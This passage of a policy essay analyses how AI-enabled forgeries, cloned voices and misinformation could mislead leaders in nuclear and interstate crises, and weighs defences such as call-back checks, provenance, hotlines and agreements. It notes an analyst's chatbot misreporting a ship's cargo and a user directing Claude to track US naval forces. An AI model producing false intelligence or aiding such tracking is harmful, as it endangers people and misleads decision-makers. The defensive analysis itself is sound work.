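In a hypothetical thousand crises like this one, 20 end in a real attack. While forgeries are rare, she acts on the message in 10 of those attacks and acts wrongly about 10 times when there is no attack. Once forgeries are common, acting on the message would lead her to act wrongly 98 times, so she is right to stop. But she then waits during all 20 attacks. If each wrong action counts as a loss of 30 and each wrong wait as a loss of 70, as before, her total loss rises from about 990 to 1,400, although no forgery has fooled her.

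An attacker could try to make the victim stop reacting by sending forgeries for weeks. In the wars Whaley studied, attackers achieved surprise more often after false alarms, which suggests that this can work.

Her new caution also has limits. It depends on her knowing that forgeries have become common. An adviser who still thinks they are rare will tell her that the chance of attack is 50% when it is 9%. Her caution also doesn't protect her when she is already frightened. If her estimate starts at 10% in a bad week, the same message still raises it to 36%, which is over the threshold. Two forged messages can also push her over the threshold in an ordinary week, raising her estimate from 2% to 34%, if she mistakes them for independent reports.

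All of this applies to evidence that AI can imitate, such as a recording, a document or a call. Cloning a general's voice does not create a false radar reading, so a leader with working sensors can discount the recording and wait for radar data if she has time.

### The liar's dividend between adversaries

Once people know that fakes are common, anyone can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend. The usual example is a politician caught on tape, like Mubarak Ardol in Sudan. The liar's dividend also matters between hostile governments, because they often end a crisis by convincing each other that they will fight if pushed or that they are not about to attack.

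A president who threatens war in a recorded call can later say that the recording was forged, which could help him back down without humiliation. But an opponent who foresees the excuse will take the threat less seriously from the start. The president may then have to move troops to be believed, which is more dangerous than a verbal threat.

Reassurance is also less convincing when impostors can fake it. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the troops gathering on her border will attack. Her counterpart phones to say it is only an exercise. If he would make that call in 80% of exercises and before 20% of attacks, the call should lower her estimate to 14%. If impostors can also make it, and such a call therefore comes before 60% of attacks, her estimate falls only to 33%. That is still above a threshold of 30%, even if the caller was genuine and telling the truth.

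A leader can reject a true denial even when no AI is involved. In 2008, India assured Zardari through a go-between that the call had been a hoax, but he didn't believe it. There is no public case of a government dismissing an adversary's real signal as a deepfake, so the argument that one could rests on logic and on how members of the public have behaved, as in Sudan. Suspicion can also persist after the facts are known. Donnelly and Wilson (2026) use the 2019 coup attempt in Gabon as a case in a paper on the dangers of synthetic media, although the president's video was genuine.

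Actions that the other side can observe directly remain valuable. Russia still notifies the Pentagon of its annual nuclear exercise, and satellite images can show whether troops go home afterwards.

### Lin's scenarios

Herbert Lin's 2026 essay on nuclear escalation describes three hypothetical crises in which AI could play a part. They involve Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists newsletter, 2026). Drollette (2026) explains in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* that AI shapes perceptions in these scenarios, contaminates intelligence, and disrupts the signals nuclear powers use to convey their intentions.

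In an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project as *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that fakes overload analysts, who have to treat every plausible lead as potentially meaningful. His reasoning therefore does not depend on a perfect forgery. In a hypothetical case, five of 50 reports matter and the staff have time to check 40. If they pick at random, they will find four of the five on average. If forgeries raise the total to 200 reports, they will find only one on average.

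The record supports some parts of this better than others. The Chinese ship is a real example of contaminated intelligence between two nuclear powers, though the contamination was accidental. There is less evidence so far that exercises cause escalation. Russia and NATO both held nuclear exercises in October 2022, during the dirty bomb campaign, and neither treated the other's as an attack. But both exercises were routine, and nobody is known to have flooded the two sides with forgeries about them. There is no comparable case involving North Korea, which has few satellites and embassies of its own to help it check an alarming report.

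Lin also writes that synthetic content often has more impact on early assessments and crisis briefings than traditional intelligence. None of the twelve cases supports this. A government can check a forgery about its own forces more easily than one about what a foreign president said to his generals. After the United States attacked Iran in early 2026, fake videos showed strikes on the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, and one post said that missiles had sunk it. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* reports that US Central Command refuted these claims.

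Lin has since made a broader argument with the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that even without forgeries, current systems can amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. The ship episode fits this argument better than it fits the fear of deepfakes.

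### Dumbacher on early warning

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) warns that an AI early-warning system might report an attack that was not happening, and that its operators would struggle to see why. AI learns from examples, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so developers would have to train the system on missile tests, space-tracking data and simulated attacks.

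A convincing deepfake might make a Russian missile test look like the start of an attack. When a warning comes in, American officials look for confirmation in both classified and open sources, including social media and foreign news. President Trump also sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them. He can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and nobody can recall a missile after launch, so a few minutes of deception could be enough to cause a nuclear strike.

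Dumbacher recalls the false alarm of 26 September 1983 at a bunker near Moscow. Tension was high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, heard an alarm for one American missile. The computer then reported four more, according to Physics Today. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and neither telescopes nor radar confirmed these five. He reported a false alarm, though he wasn't certain.

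The popular version, in which one man's hunch prevented a nuclear war, probably overstates the danger. Soviet commanders had other sources to consult, and their radars would have continued to show no missiles. But Petrov's reasoning illustrates what a check requires. He knew what an attack should look like, he had a second source, and he was free to disbelieve the machine. A modern AI system could also include knowledge of what an attack should look like. An officer who has seen the system proved right for years may find it harder to disbelieve.

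Dumbacher concludes that AI could already make leaders see an attack that isn't there. That is a reasonable warning, but her examples are milder, such as a 2023 deepfake in which Putin seemed to declare full mobilisation. Some people believed it, but she names no government that prepared for a wider war as a result. There is better evidence for her worry about AI in intelligence work, because the ship episode happened only months after she wrote.

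### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics address a different fear, that a machine will launch nuclear missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government will allow this because leaders are too sure of their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing of all. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

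The essay is less reassuring about manipulation. It counts deception among the ways AI makes a war started by humans more likely, and says that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. It cites American and Pakistani leaders who reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online, but sharing a false image is far less drastic than ordering an attack because of one.

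A sceptic could argue that the people and institutions around a leader protect against manipulation. American staff caught every past false missile warning before it reached the president for a decision. Wilde also sees institutions, rather than detection software, as the backstop against deepfakes. AI may strengthen those institutions. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* predicts that it will help with intelligence analysis and early warning, though the paper also lists deepfakes in a national crisis as a strategic risk.

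The cases largely support this view, but they also show how slow the correction can be. Pakistan's jets were flying armed patrols before anyone reached the real Mukherjee, and American aircraft had taken off before anyone reread the intelligence on the Chinese ship. In June 2026, three months before CNN's report, the AI Frontiers essay said that nobody had linked the use of AI in the Iran war to researchers' worries.

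The same essay estimates that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could also cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to under 10. It adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, which would favour whoever's false report arrives first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that an opaque recommendation from an AI tool can bias a decision-maker towards acting, even when the tool is unrelated to nuclear weapons. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, the former US official Christopher Ford thinks it highly likely that AI will increasingly support national leaders in nuclear decisions.

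Redundancy protects decisions best where governments have deliberately built it in, as they have for missile warning. Calls to a president's office and finished intelligence reports are less well protected, because one tired official may be the only check on them. A forgery is therefore much more likely to cause an unnecessary alert, a wrongful boarding or a lost concession than a nuclear launch, although some crises escalate through alerts and boardings.

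### Is it fake, who made it, and who ordered it?

Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation, with enough confidence to act on it. Investigators have to find out whether a message is fake, who made it and who ordered it, and these questions take very different lengths of time to answer.

Governments usually determined fairly quickly whether a message was fake. Zelenskyy's office disowned the surrender video immediately, and Cardin ended his call. It took about a day to settle the Mukherjee impersonation, three to four days for the Marcos recording, and up to two and a half weeks for the Rubio impersonation. The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust* says the Rubio messages drew a few responses before cybersecurity teams confirmed they were fake.

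Identifying the impostors took longer, except when they wanted attention. The men who called Duda posted the recording a week later. Dawn's account of the prisoner who probably called Zardari appeared a year after the call and relied on anonymous investigators. Nobody has publicly identified the person who called Cardin, more than two years later, or the person who posed as Rubio, about a year and a half after the first messages.

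It is harder still to establish who gave the order. Duda's callers deny working with the Kremlin, and Dawn could not establish whether the prisoner in Hyderabad had instructions from Lashkar-e-Taiba. The best-documented order in the table is for the Normandy deception, and historians have the papers only because the governments behind it opened their files decades later. Even when the sender is known, as with Shoigu, the purpose may be unclear.

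A leader in a crisis mostly needs to know whether a message is true, and may need to know within minutes. She can safely ignore a forged threat without knowing who forged it. Identifying the forger can wait for phone records, account details and payment records, which investigators often have to request from foreign companies. Proof of who ordered the operation may depend on an informant, a defector or a leak, and is urgent only if she wants to punish someone.

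Officials who discover a forgery during a confrontation are tempted to answer all three questions at once, because the obvious suspect is the government they are already confronting.

### How a third party can provoke two states

A government might blame its rival for a deception that a third party carried out to make the two fight. Schelling and Burns raised this possibility in the 1950s, when the third party would have needed an explosion or something like it. Byman and colleagues observe that nearly any actor in a conflict can now produce realistic audio and video of an opponent's leaders. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, asks how non-nuclear states and non-state actors might use AI to put pressure on nuclear states. *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020), from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a scenario with India,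 Pakistan and a non-state actor.

Only the first step in such a provocation has to be fake, because the reactions to it are real. When a forged threat appears to come from one government, a second government puts its aircraft on alert. The first government sees the alert, knows of no innocent reason for it, and takes its own precautions, which seem to confirm the threat. Exposing the forgery at that point removes the original cause of the dispute, but each government still has to decide how to interpret the other's military preparations.

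Escalation after the call to Zardari followed this path for about a day and then stopped. Pakistan put jets in the air, but there were no reports of an Indian alert in response, and Rice reached Mukherjee. Each side wrongly blamed people in the other's country, as a provocateur would want. If Dawn's investigators were right, a prisoner with a smuggled phone had deceived both governments.

### What a wrong accusation would cost

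A false accusation gives an innocent government a grievance in the middle of a crisis, and that government may respond to the accusation rather than to the facts. The real culprit goes unpunished and learns that the method works. Other countries will be slower to believe the next accusation, even if it is true.

The reasoning behind the action threshold also applies to accusations. If a wrong accusation would do four times as much harm as a right one would do good, a government should be more than 80% sure before making it. Asking the suspected government privately requires far less certainty than imposing sanctions, because a mistake would do so little harm. Staying silent can also do harm, since a government that never names anyone gives impostors no reason to stop.

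Sometimes leaders are manipulated through a false accusation. Putin blamed Ukraine for an attack on his residence, and Shoigu accused Ukraine of planning to set off a dirty bomb. In both cases the deceiver named a false culprit, so the target could assign blame without investigating.

### What AI changes in the traces

AI removes some of the clues that expose deception. The false Macron spoke English in an attempted French accent. Bad grammar cast doubt on some of the photos behind Russia's stories about Ukrainian radiological plots. Someone using a voice clone and a language model can avoid such slips or add them on purpose.

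Clues that are easy to plant are weak evidence of who was responsible. If Russian impostors and people trying to frame Russia would each leave traces of Russian in 70% of cases, finding those traces doesn't help investigators choose between the two. Identifying the voice-cloning tool also helps little if a family of extortionists in Mexico and an intelligence service can use the same one.

Using AI can also create new evidence, because the companies that run the models can see how people use them. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had directed Claude to help track US naval forces from public information and had asked about weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. A record of such requests reveals much more about someone's purpose than a phone number does, but it does not establish who gave the orders. A forger who runs a downloadable model on his own computer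 leaves no such record with any company.

Ordinary carelessness may remain the best source of evidence for attribution. Pakistani officials found phones and SIM cards in the prisoner's cell, GoLaxy's engineers befriended the company's own fake accounts, and the teenager who invented a coup in France talked about it willingly. None of these traces depended on how good the forgery was.

Investigators also have to consider that a false report may have no culprit, because an AI tool can produce one without anyone intending it, as the analyst's chatbot did. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, the US government could have truthfully explained that a chatbot had misread the cargo, but the Chinese government might not have believed it.

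## Protecting leaders' decisions

Staff can expose most impostors within minutes by ending the contact and calling the supposed caller on a number they already have. Calling back does not help against a genuine minister who lies or a chatbot that gets a ship's cargo wrong, so a government also needs ways to check what it is told and advisers who are free to question it. These safeguards all take time, and leaders have little of it in a crisis.

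### Checking who is calling

Call-back verification has five steps:

1. The operator writes down the caller's name, number and message, and promises that someone will ring back.
2. The operator ends the call, however important or impatient the caller sounds.
3. A second official finds the caller's office in a directory that the government drew up before the crisis.
4. That official rings the office and asks whether its minister wants to talk.
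5. The minister's own staff bring him to the phone, and only then does the leader join.

The most important part of a call-back check is the directory that the number comes from. The FBI tells people to find a number independently of the message they received. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) warns that callers can fake the number a phone displays, and recommends using a channel the recipient has confirmed before. The procedure that Zardari's staff skipped in 2008 was weaker because, according to Dawn, it ended with ringing back "on the given number". Ringing back exposes an impostor who has only faked a ministry's number on the display, since the call reaches the real ministry, but it fails if he gave out his own number and answers it himself.

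Officials with a good directory can check a caller's identity in a few minutes. In 2008 the check took most of a day, partly because Rice's staff could not find the real Mukherjee. The directory should list deputies and duty officers who always know where their minister is. It needs updating whenever a government changes, and anyone who steals a copy gets a list of targets.

A code phrase is faster. Two offices agree on it in person, and the caller has to give it before the conversation starts. The FBI suggests that families do the same with a secret word. Anyone listening in learns the phrase, so offices need a list of single-use phrases. People can also improvise a question. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones to impersonate US* recalls a Ferrari executive who stopped an impostor by asking about a book the real person had recommended. A question like that takes seconds,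 but it fails if the impostor has read the two people's messages, and a prime minister may feel too embarrassed to quiz a president.

The equipment at each end of an authenticated government line proves its identity with secret keys, so nobody has to recognise a voice. Such lines depend on cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the algorithms now in use (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). Authenticated lines can also fail in simpler ways, for instance if an intruder gets into the room at the other end or if leaders find the equipment too much trouble to use.

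Leaders' private phones are the hardest problem. An encrypted app protects messages in transit between two accounts but doesn't establish who opened either account. The person who posed as Marco Rubio on Signal used an email address as a display name, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, and anyone can type an email address into that field. A government could ban such apps, but a president who likes to answer his own phone will probably ignore the ban. He might accept a narrower rule that lets him talk to anyone but requires his staff to confirm a request or threat through an official channel before he acts on it. That rule would have prevented the alarm in Islamabad, but it wouldn't have protected the information Duda gave away.

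Listening for signs of a fake voice is the weakest check. The Canadian advice is to listen for a flat tone or choppy sentences. The FBI also recommends listening closely, but warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

### How much a check restores

The earlier example of the action threshold shows why verification matters. At first, a message that appears in 50% of real attacks would have raised the leader's estimated probability of an attack from 2% to about 50%, above her threshold of 30%. Once forgeries became ten times as common, the same message raised it to only 9%.

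Suppose her staff now check every such message, and the check exposes nine forgeries in ten and passes every genuine message. If all the false messages are forgeries, the share of cases without an attack in which a message gets through falls from 10% back to 1%. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

The message is again as useful to the leader as it was before forgeries became common. Across a thousand such crises, her total loss falls from 1,400 to about 990.

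A less thorough check can still help, but it has to expose a little over three-quarters of the forgeries to keep her estimate above 30% when a message passes. If it exposes only half, a message that passes raises her estimate to 17%, and she is right to keep waiting. Rejecting genuine warnings also increases her loss. If the check catches nine forgeries in ten but rejects one genuine warning in five, she waits during 12 of the 20 real attacks instead of 10, and her loss rises to about 1,130.

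These rates are invented, and governments do not publish how often their checks succeed. The calculation also assumes that genuine messages are honest, but Shoigu's claim about a dirty bomb was genuine and dishonest.

### Recordings and documents

Leaders may have nobody to call to confirm that a recording is real. Detection software looks for traces that AI leaves in a file and gives an answer within seconds or minutes. It has often been very accurate in tests, but those tests used fakes similar to the ones it was trained on.

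*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than they had previously on a standard measure of accuracy. Guessing earns half the maximum score on that measure, so some did little better than chance. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Forgers and the companies that sell detectors have both had two more years to improve since then.

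Even a good detector of fake recordings gives many false alarms when most recordings are genuine. Suppose an office receives 1,000 recordings, of which 50 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine recordings, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. An adviser who trusts them will discard real evidence. A pass is more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 recordings that pass are fake. But a forger who has the same software can keep revising a fake until it passes.

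Byman and colleagues expect that detecting fake recordings will eventually become impossible, or too slow to use on a large scale. They would prefer governments to keep a verifiable record of where each recording came from and who has handled it.

The main public standard for such a record is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that wrote it. It lets a camera or editing program attach a signed history to a file, so anyone can see whether the file has changed since the last signature. But many platforms remove the history when a user uploads a file, and most genuine footage has never had one, so a missing history does not show that footage is fake. A signature also does not show that the scene was real. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken.

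Provenance works better for what a government publishes. If a president's office signs every broadcast, soldiers can reject an unsigned order to surrender, provided their phones can check for the signature. Signing does less against the liar's dividend, because a leader who wants to be able to disown a recording will not sign it.

Byman and colleagues suggest confirming orders sent during an operation through a separate source, such as a verification code. They recommend extra suspicion of intelligence that rests on one source. They also warn that while careful analysts take time to check a video, less careful ones offer their own assessments, which may help a fake spread. Sending the leader an early note that says "unconfirmed, answer expected by 4 p.m." might be safer than staying silent during the check.

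A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Radar, an ambassador's own observation or the paper copy of a manifest can each contradict a forged recording, because the forger would have to corrupt each one separately. This kind of check stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship, though only at the last moment.

### The people around the leader

A rule for checking calls offers little protection if frightened staff can waive it, as Zardari's staff did. According to Dawn, Pakistan afterwards rewrote its procedures and added more checks, but staff may skip those too. It would help more to require a second official, from another department, to approve any waiver. Operators also need to know that the leader will support them if they keep a real president waiting for ten minutes while they check the call.

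Some governments appoint a person to argue against the prevailing view. This can be done in an hour, and it gives a junior official permission to say that a report looks too convenient. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a group thinks better when someone sincerely disagrees than when someone plays the part. Colleagues can discount an assigned critic because they know he would have objected to anything. A leader may therefore gain more from inviting an official who already has doubts to speak than from appointing a critic.

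Intelligence agencies also teach analysts set methods. In the best-known one, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This method seems well suited to detecting deception because it makes the analyst consider an explanation the deceiver wants to hide.

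The evidence that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses improves analysts' judgment is poor. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same intake. The trained group judged better which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%.

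Averaging analysts' estimates is quick if they have already written them down separately. But it reduces only the errors that differ between analysts. If they have all read the same forged report, the average will be wrong too.

Training in how to estimate probabilities has a better record. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that about an hour of training made volunteers in a forecasting tournament 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained forecasters. However, those volunteers had weeks to think, and nobody was planting false evidence for them.

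A leader can also commit in advance to pausing before any step she cannot take back. The pause would apply to a missile strike but not to calling up an extra shift of radar operators, which is easy to reverse. The threshold example shows roughly when a pause is worthwhile. After the message, she puts the chance of an attack at 51%. If she acts at once, there is a 49% chance that there is no attack and she loses 30, an expected loss of about 15. If waiting an hour would tell her for certain whether the attack is real, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay would lose her less than about 29 in a real attack, compared with 70 for not acting at all.

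In a bad week, when the same message raises the leader's estimate to 85%, the delay is worthwhile only if it does less than about 5 in harm. A forger would choose such a week, when a pause is hardest to justify. The solution is to develop faster checks before a crisis, because she will not accept a slow one during it. A fixed delay is also unsafe for the few decisions where minutes count, because an enemy who learns that she always waits an hour can plan around it.

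Exercises can show whether staff follow these rules under pressure. An organiser might slip a cloned voice or a forged cable into a war game and time how long the staff take to check it. Shanahan calls exercises and war games essential but insufficient for studying AI near nuclear decisions, because no simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis.

Evidence from office security suggests that training helps only modestly. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month study in which more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system received simulated phishing emails. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A president's office is much smaller and can practise one procedure until it becomes routine, so it may do better. Exercises are probably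 most useful for finding flaws in the procedure itself, such as an out-of-date phone directory.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure when generative AI is used in any assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies of how ordinary intelligence and planning systems could influence such decisions, since there may be no time to investigate this during a crisis. Disclosure takes very little effort and might have made officers look sooner at the report on the Chinese ship. But generative AI is now so common in the Pentagon that the label could appear on almost everything, and staff would soon stop reading it. The label would be more useful if it described what the model did, such as translating an intercept or drawing the conclusion, and linked each claim to the original report.

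### Hotlines

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how the two governments then quickly agreed on a direct link. Washington proposed it in December 1962, Moscow accepted in April, and the link began working on 30 August 1963.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was originally a pair of teleprinters that carried only text, not the red telephone shown in films. Marsden explains in *The presidential hotline* that voice encryption was too limited and the risk of misunderstanding too great. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which avoided miscommunication and gave the reader more time to interpret a message, according to Crypto Museum. The link now uses secure email.

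Sources disagree about whether the Moscow–Washington hotline ever carried speech. IEEE-USA InSight says nobody considered a voice link, while The Moscow Times (2013) reports that one was added decades later and that presidents have preferred phone calls since the 1990s.

The reasons for choosing text for the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963 also apply to cloned voices. A written message leaves a record that advisers can read together, and no one can be led to trust it by a familiar voice. The protection against forgery comes from the hotline's terminals, which show where a message originated. The text itself is no harder to forge than speech, since a language model can write a convincing letter from a president.

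Authentication would make honest reassurance more believable. In the earlier example of troops on a border, a phone call saying that they were only exercising should have lowered a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 40% to 14%, but the possibility of impostors left it at 33%. If an authenticated line stops nine impostors in ten, the call lowers her estimate to about 17%, well below her threshold. Simon and Simon argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline* that the hotline has helped crisis stability by letting leaders trust each other temporarily.

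Miller warns that a malign government could exploit that trust by sending false information over a hotline, and he shows that even honest messages can worsen a crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages. These helped to arrange a ceasefire, but in one of them the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash and a "grave catastrophe", and President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. A hotline also bypasses most of the government, including the officials best placed to spot a lie, unless the leader insists on having them in the room.

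Some hotlines between governments are hardly used. *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) found no sign that the line between the American and Chinese leaders, agreed in 1997, had ever carried a call, even after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. The two countries' defence ministries had rarely used their own line.

India and Pakistan have several hotlines of uneven quality. The heads of military operations have had one since 1971. It was noisy and unreliable for a long time, though recent reports suggested that a fibre-optic connection had improved it. The two armies agreed the ceasefire of May 2025 at this level. The prime ministers' line runs through the same military offices and has gone in and out of service several times. The foreign ministries set up a link in 2004 to clear up misunderstandings in a crisis. The 2008 hoax caused such a misunderstanding,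 but Dawn does not mention anyone using the link that weekend. By 2022 experts assumed it was obsolete. After the Mumbai attacks the two governments agreed to set up another line to deal with terrorism, but it may never have opened.

A hotline that nobody uses in calm periods is unlikely to work in a crisis. Operators at each end should know one another and test the line regularly. The crews of the Moscow link, for example, sent test messages. Routine traffic also helps. Since 1988, centres in Washington and Moscow that are separate from the hotline have exchanged notifications required by arms control agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

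### Exposing a plot in advance

A government that learns of a planned deception can announce it before it happens. On 3 February 2022, American officials said that Russia was preparing a video of a staged Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, to use as a pretext for war. Ukrainian officials had also warned of deepfakes before one of Zelenskyy surrendering appeared, so his office could point out that they had expected it.

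Early disclosure gives other leaders a reason to doubt the story before it frightens them. It may have helped Western governments reject the dirty bomb claim within a day, since they had heard about Russian pretexts all year. It did not prevent the invasion, which began three weeks after the warning about the video. It is also impossible to show that disclosure made Russia drop a particular plan, because an abandoned plan looks the same as one that never existed.

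An agency that publishes a secret can lose the source it came from. Clearing the release also takes hours or days, so disclosure is useless against a surprise phone call. Disclosure also works only if people believe it. When a reporter asked for evidence of the planned video, the State Department's spokesman offered none beyond the announcement itself. A government that is wrong once will have more trouble convincing people of its next warning, and a dishonest government could invent a plot, as Russia did in October 2022. A private briefing that shows allies the evidence may protect particular leaders better and with less risk.

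### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries have announced four relevant understandings since 2024, and none is a treaty.

| Date | Understanding | What exists in writing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each side's summary of the meeting | Any way to verify it |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Each side's list of outcomes | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
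| September 2026 | A memorandum on military crisis communication | A promise to conclude it | The memorandum |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | No written statement released after the talks | Exact terms and any account of how it will work |

At their meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. Shanahan stresses that the statement is not binding.

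The September 2026 commitments followed Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI channel and says the two militaries will conclude their memorandum "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls China's statement light on details. On the American side, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

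The November understanding is the least firm. It rests on a television interview after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

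Promises of human control are meant to keep a machine from starting a war by itself, but they don't protect against manipulation of the human in charge. A president who ordered a strike because of a forged recording would still comply with both the 2024 and the 2026 understandings.

The incident channel could help more if the two governments define incidents to include forgeries of their leaders and false reports produced by AI. American officials could have used it to ask about the Chinese ship's cargo, though they might not have wanted to reveal which intercepts the chatbot had read. The channel will also need its own authentication, since a forger could send a fake message marked as an official AI incident.

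### Limits on governments' own deepfakes

States could promise not to deepfake one another's leaders. Each state has an interest in being believed when its president calls to say that no attack is coming, and deepfakes by its own intelligence service could make such calls less credible. A promise would also give officials grounds to object when someone in their government proposes a deepfake operation.

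An agreement between governments to ban deepfakes would be hard to enforce, because investigators often cannot establish who made a forgery, let alone who ordered it. A government could break the agreement through pranksters it denies knowing. A ban on deepfakes alone also would not have covered the hoax calls to Zardari and Duda, which are not known to have involved AI. A better rule would ban impersonating another country's leader or commanders to its officials or forces, by any method. Nuclear powers might follow such a rule in a crisis, when both sides fear a mistake, and ignore it the rest of the time.

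Byman and colleagues propose a broader code of conduct for governments, perhaps negotiated at the United Nations. They admit that states already using deepfakes may be unenthusiastic, but think even these states might accept limits to protect industry or health care. As a precedent, they cite the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which they call flawed but which helps countries share information for investigations. Sharing evidence about forgeries could be useful even if the code itself proved weak.

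They also want the United States to set up a "Deepfakes Equities Process". Before any agency used a deepfake against an important target, officials from every department the deepfake might affect would weigh the benefits against the harm. The process would be modeled on the one the US government uses to decide whether to exploit a newly discovered software flaw or tell the manufacturer so it can be fixed.

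The case for a review is that an operation can cause harm that does not fall on the agency running it. Byman and colleagues recall reports that the United States used a vaccination programme in Pakistan to help confirm where Osama bin Laden was living, which damaged trust in later health campaigns. Their example of a tempting use is a faked order from a Russian general that might save a besieged town. Diplomats, if consulted, would object that the order might also leave Russian officers less willing to believe a genuine American message the following week.

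A review of this kind binds only the government that adopts it, and the reviewers would probably meet in secret, so outsiders could not tell whether they ever rejected a proposal. Review is also too slow for a proposal made during a crisis, unless officials have already decided what they will never do. A sensible first prohibition would be on impersonating the leader of a nuclear-armed state to that leader's own forces.
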